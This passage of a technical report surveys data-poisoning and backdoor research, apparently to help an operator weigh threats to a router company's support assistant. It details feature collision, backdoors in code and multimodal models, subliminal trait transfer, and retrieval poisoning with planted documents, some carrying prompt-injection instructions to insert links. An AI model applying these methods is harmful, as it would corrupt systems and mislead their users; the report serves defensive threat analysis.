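In this formula, $g$ is the encoder, $t$ is the target (the faulty router), $b$ is the starting photograph (the working router) and $p$ is the finished poison. The first term pulls the poison's embedding towards the target's. The second keeps the picture looking like $b$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. A member of staff who sees the poison labels it "working", which is correct. When the company trains the final layer, the layer has to put the poison's embedding on the "working" side of its boundary. The target's embedding is almost in the same place, so it usually ends up on that side too, even though the attacker never changes the target photograph.

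Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that told dogs from fish, using the public InceptionV3 network as the frozen encoder and 900 training images of each animal. They ran the attack on 1,099 different targets, one at a time. A single poisoned image was enough every time, and accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2% on average, from 99.5%. They warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. Their final layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poison.

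The attack was much harder when the victim retrained all the layers. The researchers tested this on a smaller network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Training on one poisoned image changed the network's early layers, which moved the image's embedding back among those of other images with its label and left the boundary almost unchanged. With about 50 poisoned images and some adjustments to the method, the attack succeeded up to 60% of the time. An operator who freezes a public encoder is therefore more vulnerable than one who retrains it, if the attacker knows which encoder it is.

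### Why poison transfers

Demontis and colleagues identified three quantities that affect whether poison designed on a surrogate also works on the real model: the size of the real model's input gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

They derive the first two from a simple case. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the real model's loss $\ell$ and may move an example a distance $\varepsilon$ from where it started. The best small move, as far as the surrogate can show, is a step along the gradient of the surrogate's own loss, $\hat{\ell}$. The real model's loss then rises by approximately

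$$\Delta \ell \approx \varepsilon \, S \, R, \qquad S = \|\nabla \ell\|, \qquad R = \frac{\nabla \hat{\ell}^{\top}\, \nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \hat{\ell}\|\;\|\nabla \ell\|}$$

Both gradients are with respect to the example. $S$ measures how sensitive the real model is to small changes and does not depend on which surrogate the attacker uses. $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In evasion, $\ell$ is the loss on the altered input. In poisoning, $\ell$ is the real model's loss on clean data after training on the altered example.

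With two features, let the real model's gradient be $(3, 4)$ and the surrogate's $(4, 3)$. Both have length 5, so

$$R = \frac{4 \times 3 + 3 \times 4}{5 \times 5} = \frac{24}{25} = 0.96$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an attacker with the real model could raise its loss by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and one with this surrogate could raise it by 0.48. If the attacker does not know about the second feature, the surrogate's gradient is $(4, 0)$, the alignment falls to $12 / (4 \times 5) = 0.6$, and the gain falls to 0.3. If the surrogate includes the second feature but has the wrong sign for its effect, with a gradient of $(4, -3)$, the alignment is zero and the attacker gains nothing. The approximation is good only for small changes or nearly linear models.

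The third quantity is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\ell}^{\,2}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\ell}\,\big]^2$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training sets the attacker might have collected from the same kind of source. When $V$ is large, the poison that looks best may work on the surrogate because of the particular examples the attacker gathered, and another model may not have the same weakness.

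Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on small classifiers that told handwritten eights from nines. Each had 500 training images, and the poison made up as much as 20% of the data. They designed the poison on several kinds of simple model, such as logistic regression, and tested it on those models, random forests and neural networks. They also varied the regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps a model simple. As expected, the poison did more damage to weakly regularised models, which have larger gradients, than to strongly regularised ones of the same kind. The better a surrogate's gradients aligned with the victim's, the closer the poison came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Some surrogates produced more damaging poison than the victim model itself did, which the researchers attributed to smoother surrogates guiding the search to better solutions.

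The best surrogate was generally regularised about as strongly as the victim, so they advise anyone simulating such an attacker to find out how strongly the victim is regularised first. For evasion, they instead advise using a simple, strongly regularised surrogate, which is usually best whatever the victim uses. Variability mattered less for poisoning than for evasion. In a repeat of the poisoning tests on photographs of faces, the simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly.

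Random forests resisted the poison well, as did neural networks when the poison was designed on strongly regularised linear surrogates. Nobody had an efficient way to design availability poison on a neural network at the time, so the study provides little evidence about how such poison would transfer between large networks. The operator can calculate $R$ by comparing the deployed model with a public model that an attacker would be likely to borrow, but an outsider cannot, because the calculation requires the deployed model's gradients.

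### Taking knowledge away one piece at a time

Suciu and colleagues measured what an attacker loses by not knowing the features, the algorithm or the training data, and by having less leverage. Their attack, StingRay, starts from examples that resemble the target and already have the label the attacker wants. It copies some of the target's features into these examples and adds them to the surrogate's training data until the surrogate misjudges the target or the budget runs out.

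They used it on two systems. The first was a neural network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. They attacked 100 targets, with at most 64 poisoned images for each. The second was their own version of Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear classifier and 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The simulated attacker tried 1,717 times to get a malicious app accepted as harmless by adding at most 425 doctored harmless apps to the training set. The attacker does not control the labels in this scenario, so the researchers built more than 19,000 such apps and submitted them to the antivirus service VirusTotal, which passed 89% of them as harmless.

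In the table, perceived success is the share of attempts that worked on the attacker's surrogate. Actual success is the share that worked on the real model when the attacker carried out only the attempts that had worked on the surrogate. A range covers two or three versions of the same test.

| What the attacker lacked | Images, perceived | Images, actual | Malware, perceived | Malware, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
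| Nothing (white-box) | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Some of the features | 84–87% | 63–71% | 77–79% | 3–12% |
| The exact algorithm or its settings | 75–83% | 65–67% | 38–42% | 33–35% |
| Part of the training data | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |
| The real training data (used a partly or wholly different set) | 70–82% | 62–69% | 36–53% | 21–29% |
| Leverage over some features | 80–83% | 70–78% | 32% | 32% |

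On the image classifier, none of the gaps in the attacker's knowledge made much difference. Poisoning designed on a surrogate with one fewer layer, or with a narrower layer, had nearly the same actual success as poisoning designed on the real network. Suciu and colleagues conclude that keeping the architecture secret adds little protection. The white-box attacker's perceived and actual figures differ because the software processed the training examples in a different order each time, so two runs on the same data produced slightly different networks.

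The attack on the malware detector mostly failed when some features were hidden from the attacker. When the attacker knew 60% of the features, 77% of attempts succeeded on the surrogate, but only 12% succeeded on the real detector. With 20% of the features, the figures were 79% and 3%. The attacker would get no warning of this from the surrogate, where the success rate stayed high. The loss is much steeper than in the two-feature example above, probably in part because the attack succeeds only if it pushes the target all the way across a boundary, and a push at 60% strength may not move it across.

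A wrong guess about the algorithm had a smaller effect, and sometimes led the attacker to abandon attempts that would have worked. When the surrogate had the right type of classifier but the wrong settings, the actual success rate was 35%. It would have been 48% if the attacker had also gone ahead with the attempts that failed on the surrogate.

Missing training data weakened the attack more. The attacker's actual success rate was 27% with a tenth of the detector's training data, compared with 50% with all of it. Suciu and colleagues think that poison depends on similar clean examples in the training set to reinforce its effect. An attacker with different data may build the poison around apps that aren't in the victim's training set.

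Limited leverage, meaning control over only some of the features, could hold back even an attacker who knew everything. When the attacker could change only the features in an app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and parts), about 40% of the total, success fell from 50% to 32%. In another experiment, the target was a system that used tweets and public databases to predict which software flaws criminals would exploit. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could post tweets but could not alter the databases, and only 6% of attempts succeeded. Attacks on a system that predicted data breaches succeeded 5% or 63% of the time, depending on how many features the attacker could influence.

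The image results probably overstate how effective the attack would be. Suciu and colleagues updated an already trained network with batches of 32 images, at least four of them poisoned. Shafahi and colleagues object that an attacker may not be able to poison that much of every batch. The malware tests did not require this, because the researchers mixed the poison into the data and trained the detector from scratch.

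Suciu and colleagues ran the same tests on an existing evasion attack, using handwritten digits, and found it far more fragile. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded 80% of the time. When they hid the borders of the images from the attacker, it fooled the surrogate in 67% or 86% of attempts, depending on the width of the border, but the real network in only 3% or 7%. The success rates on the surrogate and the real network were 99% and 10% when the surrogate had one layer fewer, and 93% and 18% when it was trained on 70% of the victim's data.

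This comparison with StingRay is only rough, because the researchers tested StingRay on different images, and other evasion attacks transfer better. Demontis and colleagues got similar transfer for evasion whether they trained the surrogate on all the data they had collected or on a fifth of it. Their attacks changed each input as much as the rules allowed. The researchers note that such attacks transfer better than those that stop at the smallest change that fools the surrogate, which may explain part of the disagreement.

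### Clean-label attacks on unknown networks

Feature collision needs the victim's encoder. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, observed that researchers had demonstrated clean-label attacks only with complete knowledge of the victim's model, and set out to make poison that would work on unknown image classifiers. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, describe the method, known as convex polytope. Instead of moving each poison on top of the target, the attacker surrounds the target with several, so that its embedding is close to a weighted average of theirs:

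$$g(t) \approx \sum_{j} c_j\, g(p_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j c_j = 1$$

The $p_j$ are the poisoned images and the $c_j$ are the weights. If a linear final layer puts all the poisoned images on one side of its boundary, it also puts any weighted average of their embeddings on that side. A different encoder will place the embeddings somewhat differently, but the target may well remain among the poisons, whereas two points that coincide in one encoder's space can easily separate in another's.

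By 2020 researchers could also attack networks that the victim trained from scratch, where the attacker has no existing encoder to study. *MetaPoison* presents a workable approximation to the two-level problem and reports the first successful clean-label poisoning of deep networks trained this way. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, used a different method, called gradient matching. Each training example pushes the network's parameters in some direction. The attacker works out which direction would make the network misjudge the target, then slightly alters correctly labelled images until they push the parameters that way when the victim trains on them. Geiping reports that this was the first method to cause a targeted error in modern networks trained from scratch on all of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs much larger than CIFAR-10, and concludes that poisoning is a credible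 threat to large systems.

Schwarzschild and colleagues were less convinced by the earlier attacks. They recreated the original tests of four of them, ran 100 random trials of each and then changed one condition at a time. Under conditions close to the original ones, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time, convex polytope 88%, a clean-label backdoor 86%, and a backdoor that kept its trigger out of the training images 69%.

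The rates fell when the researchers trained the victim in more usual ways. With data augmentation, which means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, feature collision dropped to 51% and convex polytope to 19%. Both also did worse when the victim used stochastic gradient descent, the dominant optimiser for image networks, instead of the optimiser in the original tests. The hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to as low as 18% on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one its inventors attacked. Some of the supposedly clean poison images were visibly distorted, and one cat was unrecognisable. All four attacks weakened when the researchers limited pixel changes more strictly.

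None of these victim models had a deliberate defence. Augmentation and the choice of optimiser are routine decisions that an outsider can't see in the finished product, and a wrong guess about them could reduce an attack's success more than a wrong guess about the architecture reduced StingRay's. An attacker who knew about them could train the surrogate the same way and might recover some of that success. Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that success could depend strongly on dataset size even when the poisoned share stayed the same, so they reject that share as a basis for comparing attacks. Souly and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion about language models.

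### A mismatch test on code models

For backdoors, an attacker can use a surrogate just to choose the examples, as Yang and colleagues did with the public encoder. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that read program code, and separately varied the attacker's knowledge of the architecture, the training settings and the data.

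In the main task, a model decides whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability, and the backdoor makes the model label vulnerable code as safe. The attacker briefly trains a surrogate on the task's data. For each candidate example, the attacker compares the surrogate's support for the answer "safe" with the trigger present and with a neutral placeholder in its place. The attacker then uses the examples where the trigger makes the most difference as the poison.

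The table shows the attack success rate against CodeBERT, a code model, when the attacker poisoned 0.3% of the training set, or about 65 examples. One trigger was a number rewritten as an equivalent sum, and the other was an inserted statement that never runs.

| How the attacker chose the examples | Rewritten number | Inserted statement |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning, for comparison | 58.1% | 56.7% |
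| At random, with no surrogate | 60.4% | 89.6% |
| With a surrogate that matched the victim | 67.8% | 93.5% |
| With a different architecture (CodeT5) | 64.8% | 91.2% |
| With very different training settings | 64.4% | 92.6% |
| With a quarter of the training data | 78.0% | 95.0% |

The first row is high because an unpoisoned model already passes more than half of the vulnerable code. Lee and colleagues stress that guessing the wrong architecture lowered the rate by at most 3.0 percentage points. For the rewritten number, however, that was almost a third of the backdoor's small effect, which fell from 9.7 points above the unpoisoned rate to 6.7. The loss was trivial for the inserted statement, because random choice already worked well.

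Oddly, the results were better with less data, and the researchers do not identify the cause. They ran each setting that used a surrogate only three times, and several of the differences in the table are no larger than the variation between runs. The study covers only CodeBERT and CodeT5, and the researchers do not know whether the method's advantage would hold for much larger code models. The attacker must also have at least part of the training set and be able to relabel examples in it.

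Since the surrogate only chooses the examples, an attacker with a poor one would often do about as well as with random choice. A misleading ranking can do worse. When Lee and colleagues deliberately kept the examples that their method ranked lowest, success with the rewritten number was 60.6%, against 84.5% for random choice with the same amount of poison. In a second task, recognising pieces of code that do the same thing, the surrogate matched the victim exactly, yet an older ranking method left one backdoor with a success rate of 8.0%, no better than on an unpoisoned model, while random choice reached 99.6%.

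### Hidden traits and shared base models

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a match between the models mattered much more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiments. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, and its output did not mention cats. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and even answering in cat puns. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and researchers also found it in small open Qwen and Gemma models.

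A human checker would find nothing suspicious in such data if someone published it for others to train on. But in the original experiments the trait passed between models that shared a base model, the general model that developers fine-tune into more specialised ones. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect dropped almost to zero when the teacher was GPT-4o and the student was a Qwen model. This fits the explanation that the hidden signal depends on the parameters both models started from. An attacker who relied on this signal would have to know which base model the victim fine-tunes, because the poison would have almost no effect if they guessed wrong.

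The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, the attack's success would also depend on how the victim fine-tunes the model. But Draganov and colleagues report that hidden preferences can also pass between models from different developers, so an operator cannot rely on an unusual base model for protection.

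## What must be known about each component

How much a wrong guess weakens an attack also depends on which component the attacker wants to poison. Researchers have measured this effect for most of the components in the router company's support assistant. Their studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

### The image encoder

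When a company adapts an image-and-text model, it typically freezes the encoder and trains the language model and the connector, which converts the encoder's embeddings into a form the language model can use. Poison in the company's own training pictures therefore leaves the encoder unchanged. The attacker still has to know or guess the encoder, because the poison works through the encoder's embeddings.

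In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked this stage of training, trying to make a model describe pictures of one thing as though they showed another. In one of four tests, they tried to make it mistake a car's check-engine light for a low-fuel light, an error much like misreading the red light on a customer's router.

Every poisoned example in this test pairs a photograph of a low-fuel light with a correct description. To write the description, the attacker captions the photograph with an existing image-and-text model, then has a language model rewrite the caption so that it clearly names the low-fuel light. The attacker also alters the photograph:

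$$\min_{p} \; \|g(p) - g(t)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - b\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$g$ is the encoder, $b$ is the photograph of the low-fuel light, $t$ is a photograph of a check-engine light and $p$ is the finished poison. The condition keeps the change to each colour value below $\varepsilon$, which the researchers set at 8 steps on a scale of 255. The method is Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision with a fixed limit on the changes. During training, the model receives an embedding close to that of a check-engine light, paired with text about a low-fuel light, and learns to connect the two. Shafahi and colleagues targeted one photograph at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues tested each attack on 200 new photographs.

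The attacker needs the encoder for this calculation, but not the connector, the language model or the clean training data. Xu and colleagues call an attacker who has the encoder "grey-box" and one who has to use another model in its place "black-box".

The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 3,500 clean examples and up to 200 poisoned ones. An attack counted as successful if the answer named the wrong thing and did not mention the right one. With 30 poisoned examples, or just under 1%, the success rate was above 60% both for the warning lights and in a test of whether the model would mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. With more than 50 examples, or 1.4%, it was above 80% for the lights and above 95% for the politicians. The model's scores on two standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the clean dataset was small, and they did not test whether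 50 examples would be enough in a much larger one.

In the remaining two tests, the goal was to make the model praise junk food as healthy and video games as good for children's physical health. Xu and colleagues found that the unpoisoned model already praised video games this way for about half the test pictures, so the attack had less to change in that test.

To simulate an attacker who does not know the model, researchers made the poison with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and used it to train LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different encoders, connectors and language-model weights. The attack became weaker but generally still worked, and adding more poison usually raised the success rate. The exception was the junk-food test with poison from MiniGPT-v2. The results appear only in graphs, so it is clear that the attack weakened but less clear by how much. Because all three parts differed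 at once, the test does not isolate the cause, but the difference in encoders probably explains most of the drop, since the attacker uses only the encoder to alter the pictures.

Not knowing how the victim processed the training images hindered the attacker less. The attack still worked in all four tests when the victim randomly resized and cropped the images, and in three of the four when the victim compressed them as JPEG files. It worked even better when the attacker applied the same cropping while making the poison. In tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, routine augmentation had weakened feature collision much more.

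A customer of the router company would have less control than this attacker, because the company's staff would write the descriptions. The attack uses correct descriptions, so staff who describe the pictures honestly would supply much of what it needs. But Xu and colleagues warn that the poison can be much weaker if the descriptions don't clearly name the intended concept. The customer would also have to get dozens of photographs into the training set.

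### Models that produce both pictures and text

Some newer models produce text and images as a single sequence of tokens. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two of them, Liquid and Janus-Pro. A request containing an ordinary word such as "proud" makes the poisoned model draw a picture with a rainbow flag. The model then uses its own picture as context and adds text the attacker chose, which might contain a link.

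An attacker without access to the model plants two kinds of training example. One pairs a request containing the trigger with the altered picture, and the other pairs the altered picture with the attacker's text. In the experiments, the poison made up about 1% of the training examples. The researchers compared this attacker with one who fine-tunes the model and publishes the poisoned version. They used the same trigger and picture for both attackers in only one case, the rainbow flag. The percentages in the table are for joint success, meaning that both the picture and the text came out as the attacker wanted.

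| Model | Attacker who only plants data | Attacker who trains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 48.4% | 57.8% |
| Janus-Pro | 90.3% | 35.0% |

Access to the parameters helped on Liquid, but the attacker who only planted data did far better on Janus-Pro. The paper's abstract gives averages of 55% with access and 63.1% without, but these come from different models. Even comparing results on the same model doesn't isolate the value of knowledge, because the attacker with access also controls the training and uses a different method. The results do show that keeping the parameters secret gives little protection against this backdoor, which relies on repeated associations.

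The attacker needs to know the order in which the model produces pictures and text. When Braun and colleagues linked the trigger directly to the text rather than through the picture, joint success fell from 48.4% to 14.8% on Liquid and from 90.3% to 22.7% on Janus-Pro. The researchers think the newly drawn picture weakens the trigger's effect by the time the model starts writing.

How the developer uses the training pairs can matter even more. Some developers train on each pair in one direction only, for example from text to picture, while others also train on the reversed pairs. Reversal disrupts the attack because both kinds of poisoned example contain the same picture, so the model learns to follow that picture sometimes with the attacker's text and sometimes with the original request. When the researchers trained Liquid equally in both directions, joint success fell from 48.4% to zero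 for the rainbow flag and from 57.2% to 2.4% for an anarchy symbol. An attacker who guesses wrong about this setting may lose only the combination of picture and text, because the trigger may still produce the unwanted picture.

### Two conditions for a planted document

A document planted on the router company's forum has to meet two conditions before it can mislead a customer. The retriever must fetch it for the customer's question, and the language model must give a different answer because of it. If the model would not otherwise give the false answer,

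$$\Pr(\text{false answer}) = \Pr(\text{fetched}) \times \Pr(\text{false answer} \mid \text{fetched})$$

PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, deals with each condition in a separate part of the document. According to *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attack copies the expected question into the document so that the document ranks highly, and adds false statements to mislead the language model. Most retrievers would probably rank a passage containing the customer's own question near the top, so the attacker needs to know the question but not the retriever's parameters.

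Shao and colleagues tested how much it matters whether an attacker knows the customers' actual questions by adapting PoisonedRAG to work from a sample of similar ones. A planted document still reached the top five retrieved documents for 82.7% of questions in HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions resemble one another, but for only 5.5% in the more varied Natural Questions.

PoisonedRAG's reported success rate also depends on how researchers count success. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) notes that the original paper reported 97% with five planted documents per question, counting a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. Qian planted one document per question, counted a success only when GPT-4 judged that the output endorsed the false answer, and got 48.2%.

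### When the attacker knows the question

Qian's own attack starts from the passage that already ranks first for the question. The attacker replaces several words at a time to bring the passage's embedding closer to the question's while keeping the text fluent. A language model then adds a sentence stating the false claim in the passage's style.

The extra sentence changes the passage's embedding and can lower its ranking, even if the sentence is on topic. The attacker replaces words in the passage to compensate. When Qian added the sentence without replacing any words, the passage reached the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% for the full method. Choosing the replacements requires a retriever's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the target retriever or a surrogate.

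Qian tested the attack on 3,452 questions from Natural Questions, with a collection of 361,000 passages and one planted document for each question. The attacker knew the exact questions and used Contriever, a public retriever, to design every planted document. Qian then changed the retriever in the target system and kept the planted documents the same.

| Retriever in the target system | Planted document in the top ten | Answer endorsed the false claim |
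|---|---|---|
| Contriever, as the attacker assumed | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five other retrievers | 64.7% | 39.3% |

A wrong guess about the retriever therefore lowered the attacker's success rate by about 20 percentage points at the first condition and 18 points at changing the answer. Qian attributes the attack's good result on DPR to that retriever's similarity to Contriever. Even with the retriever on which it did worst, the attack changed about a third of the answers, so hiding the retriever's name would not have stopped it.

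In a control experiment where the planted document contained no false claim, the judge still counted 21.3% of answers as endorsing the claim. Qian calls these successes incidental. Some of the successes in the last column may therefore not come from the planted claim, so the retrieval figures are probably a better guide to the effect of a wrong guess.

The size of the collection also matters, because a planted document competes with genuine ones. With the right retriever and 21 million passages, 74.2% of the planted documents reached the top ten and 41.5% of the answers endorsed the false claim. The router company's help pages and forum would be a much smaller collection, which favours the attacker.

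### When the attacker does not know the question

Many attackers cannot predict what a customer will ask. Shao and colleagues designed their attack for this situation. It is meant to make the language model recommend the attacker's website while answering the question correctly. The planted documents contain instructions to include a link to it, so they are also a form of prompt injection.

The attacker gathers a varied set of stand-in questions and groups them by topic. Each planted document contains the text about the link, some words common in the questions, and a string of tokens that the attacker optimises on a copy of the retriever to bring the document's embedding closer to those of the stand-in questions. With Contriever and Natural Questions, the retriever fetched no planted documents when the string was removed, so retrieval depended almost entirely on the part that the attacker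 had fitted to one retriever.

When the attacker had the right retriever, a planted document reached the top five for 37.7% of the questions in Natural Questions and 97.6% of those in HotpotQA. These figures assume the attacker can plant a large number of documents, equal to 0.5% of the collection, or more than 13,000 for the 2.7 million passages behind Natural Questions. The stand-in questions also came from the same benchmark as the test questions, and an outsider guessing at customers' questions would probably have a less representative set.

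Shao and colleagues then tested the documents on other retrievers, using Natural Questions. They counted a success if any planted document ranked in the top fifty.

| Retriever in the target system | Designed on Contriever | Designed on SimCSE |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 69.0% | 20.6% |
| SimCSE | 5.1% | 41.8% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 3.2% | 4.6% |
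| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large | 5.4% | 5.6% |

The abstract describes the attack as effective when transferred between retrievers. It transferred better than the older method it was compared with, but an attacker who designed it on Contriever lost more than nine-tenths of the retrievals if the target system used a different retriever. Counting any passage retrieved in the top fifty is also a generous test, since many systems pass far fewer passages to the language model.

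The results probably differ from Qian's because the documents are retrieved for different reasons. Qian's documents start as relevant passages about a known question, and all retrievers are designed to measure relevance. Shao and colleagues' documents depend on an optimised string that has little meaning outside the retriever it was made for. In terms of the earlier theory of transfer, two retrievers' gradients may align when the aim is to make a passage more relevant to its subject, but align much less when the aim is to find strings of tokens that get it retrieved for unrelated questions.

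### Designing on several retrievers at once

An attacker who cannot identify the retriever can design on several. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, fine-tuned a small language model to write poison for a known question. Their attacker cannot query the target system and has no inside knowledge of it. During fine-tuning, the small model earns a reward for poison whose embedding is close to that of the question on average across three public embedding models:

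$$R_{\text{emb}}(p) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{i=1}^{3} \cos\big(E_i(p),\, E_i(q)\big)$$

In this formula, $p$ is the poison text, $q$ is the question and $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ are the embedding models. Text that exploits a peculiarity of one model raises only one of the three terms, so the reward is higher for text that is close to the question in all three. Such text is also more likely to be close to the question in a fourth model. A separate reward favors poison text that shares words with the question, in case the target system searches by keyword.

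When the researchers used only one embedding model for fine-tuning, the attack improved mainly against systems with the same retriever. Fine-tuning with all three embedding models made the attack more successful against those retrievers and against three search methods not used in fine-tuning: another embedding model, a keyword search and an engine that combines both kinds of search. Hu and colleagues describe the retrieval rates as near-perfect throughout, but they show the comparison only in graphs.

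Their main result, a success rate of 88% on questions about the Harry Potter books, comes from a test in which the target system used one of the three embedding models from the fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how well the attack works on an unfamiliar retriever. The researchers also tested the attack without any retriever by removing the rewards for retrieval. The system still fetched the poison for 66% of the questions, compared with 100% for the complete method, because a short text that answers a known question is already relevant to it.

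Hu and colleagues also examined two gaps in an attacker's knowledge that earlier studies had mostly ignored. Customers rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expects, and companies cut documents into chunks before indexing them, which can split the poison in two. During training, the researchers therefore rewarded poison that worked for several phrasings and still worked in at least one piece after a random cut. Rephrasing the questions then lowered the attack's success by only 7%, while the earlier attacks they tested lost 40–50%. Without training for rephrasing and chunking, success fell from 88% to about 60%.

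The attacker's knowledge of the language model hardly affected the outcome. Using a surrogate with 0.6 billion parameters, the attacker succeeded 86% to 92% of the time against several target models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qian's results also varied little across four older language models, from 48.6% to 57.5%. Models were harder to mislead about well-established facts such as the speed of light, where what they had learned in training could outweigh the planted document.

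Shao and colleagues found a much larger difference between language models. When each system read twenty passages, GPT-4o-mini included the attacker's link in 31.1% of answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 56.0%, although both received the same documents and the attacker had not tailored the poison to either model. The choice of language model can therefore change the damage considerably, even when knowing the model in advance would not have helped the attacker write the document.

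### Reranking and mixed search

Many systems rerank the retriever's results before passing them to the language model. The reranker, a second and usually slower model, reads each retrieved passage together with the question and reorders the passages. Some systems use hybrid search, which combines embeddings with keyword matching. An outsider may not know that a company uses either.

Qian measured both, starting from the attack on the known retriever. "Prepared for" means the attacker designed the attack using the same reranker, along with a keyword score where the system used hybrid search.

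| Search in the target system | Top ten | False claim endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Embeddings and a reranker | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Embeddings and a reranker the attacker prepared for | 79.4% | 51.2% |
| Hybrid search and a reranker | 67.3% | 41.5% |
| Hybrid search and a reranker the attacker prepared for | 71.6% | 44.1% |

Knowing about the reranker raised the attacker's success rate, measured by the system's final answers, by 4.4 percentage points, or 2.6 when the system also used hybrid search. Adding reranking and hybrid search lowered the success rate by more than that, whether or not the attacker knew about them. Hu and colleagues' poison was harder to suppress, succeeding 78% of the time against a system with a reranker, and they describe the effect of reranking as limited. Keyword matching also gave little protection,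 because their method had favored poison that shared words with the query from the start.

### User ratings

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study had to know or assume that the company trains on ratings, and had to find a question to which the model sometimes gave the false answer. An attacker can find such a question by trying different wordings, which requires query access but no knowledge of the model's architecture or parameters.

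Hillel and colleagues argue that such ratings can do harm even though the attacker collects them in contrived conversations that ordinary customers would never have. A few hundred examples had measurable effects, which persisted when the researchers mixed in honest feedback. The researchers also call the attack general, but its failure on open questions about the invented fact counts against that description.

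The same attack strategy produced very different results against two training methods, KTO and DPO. A rater may therefore put the same effort into attacking two companies and have much more success against one, without being able to tell in advance which is more vulnerable. Because the strategy did not change, the difference does not measure how much a wrong guess would weaken an attack.

### Ease of access and the need for knowledge

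User ratings and documents in a search index are the easiest data to reach, since an ordinary account may be enough. Documents give the attacker faster results and more control over the content than ratings do. Training pictures are harder to reach because the attacker must get dozens of them past the people who select and describe the data, or publish them and hope that a developer collects them.

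How much an attacker needs to know varies widely, even for the retriever alone. An attacker who wants to falsify the answer to one predictable question, such as how to reset a certain router, can succeed fairly often with a surrogate retriever or none at all, so the company gains little by hiding its retriever. But if the attacker wants a document to appear for whatever customers ask, guessing the wrong retriever may make the attack almost entirely ineffective. Secrecy is much more useful there, unless the attacker can identify the retriever from the system's behaviour. For the image encoder, the experiments show that guessing correctly helps but do not quantify how much.

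In the table, the success rate before an arrow is with the knowledge and the rate after it is without, except in entries that describe a change in the developer's training.

| Component | Entry point | Knowledge needed | Measured loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder, with a language model trained behind it | Pictures and descriptions used for fine-tuning | The encoder | Lower success with another model's encoder, shown only in graphs (Xu and colleagues) |
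| Unified image-and-text model | Training pairs, for example from the web | The order in which the model produces picture and text, and how the developer uses the pairs, but not the parameters | Joint success 48% → 15% and 90% → 23% without the link through the picture; 57% → 2% when the developer trained in both directions (Braun and colleagues) |
| Retriever, question known | One document in the index | The question, and preferably the retriever | Without the right retriever: top ten 84.6% → 64.7%, false answer 57.5% → 39.3% (Qian) |
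| Retriever, question unknown | Many documents in the index | The retriever, and the kind of questions customers ask | Without the right retriever: top fifty 69% → 3–5%, or 42% → 5–21% (Shao and colleagues) |
| Reranker | The same documents | Which reranker the system uses | False answer 51.2% → 46.8% (Qian) |
| Language model, through ratings | Customers' ratings | That the company trains on ratings, and a question that sometimes produces the false answer | No direct measurement; a different training method reduced the multiple-choice effect from 51% to about 11% (Hillel and colleagues) |
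| Language model, through training documents | Web pages and public datasets | Which sources the developer collects and when, but not the model | No clear loss from not knowing the model's size: 250 documents worked at all four sizes that Souly and colleagues tested |

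## What technical reports and published code reveal

An attacker may be able to learn which encoder or retriever the router company uses from its technical reports, published code or job advertisements. Companies publish these for customers, researchers and recruits, and an outsider can study them without leaving any trace in the support assistant's logs.

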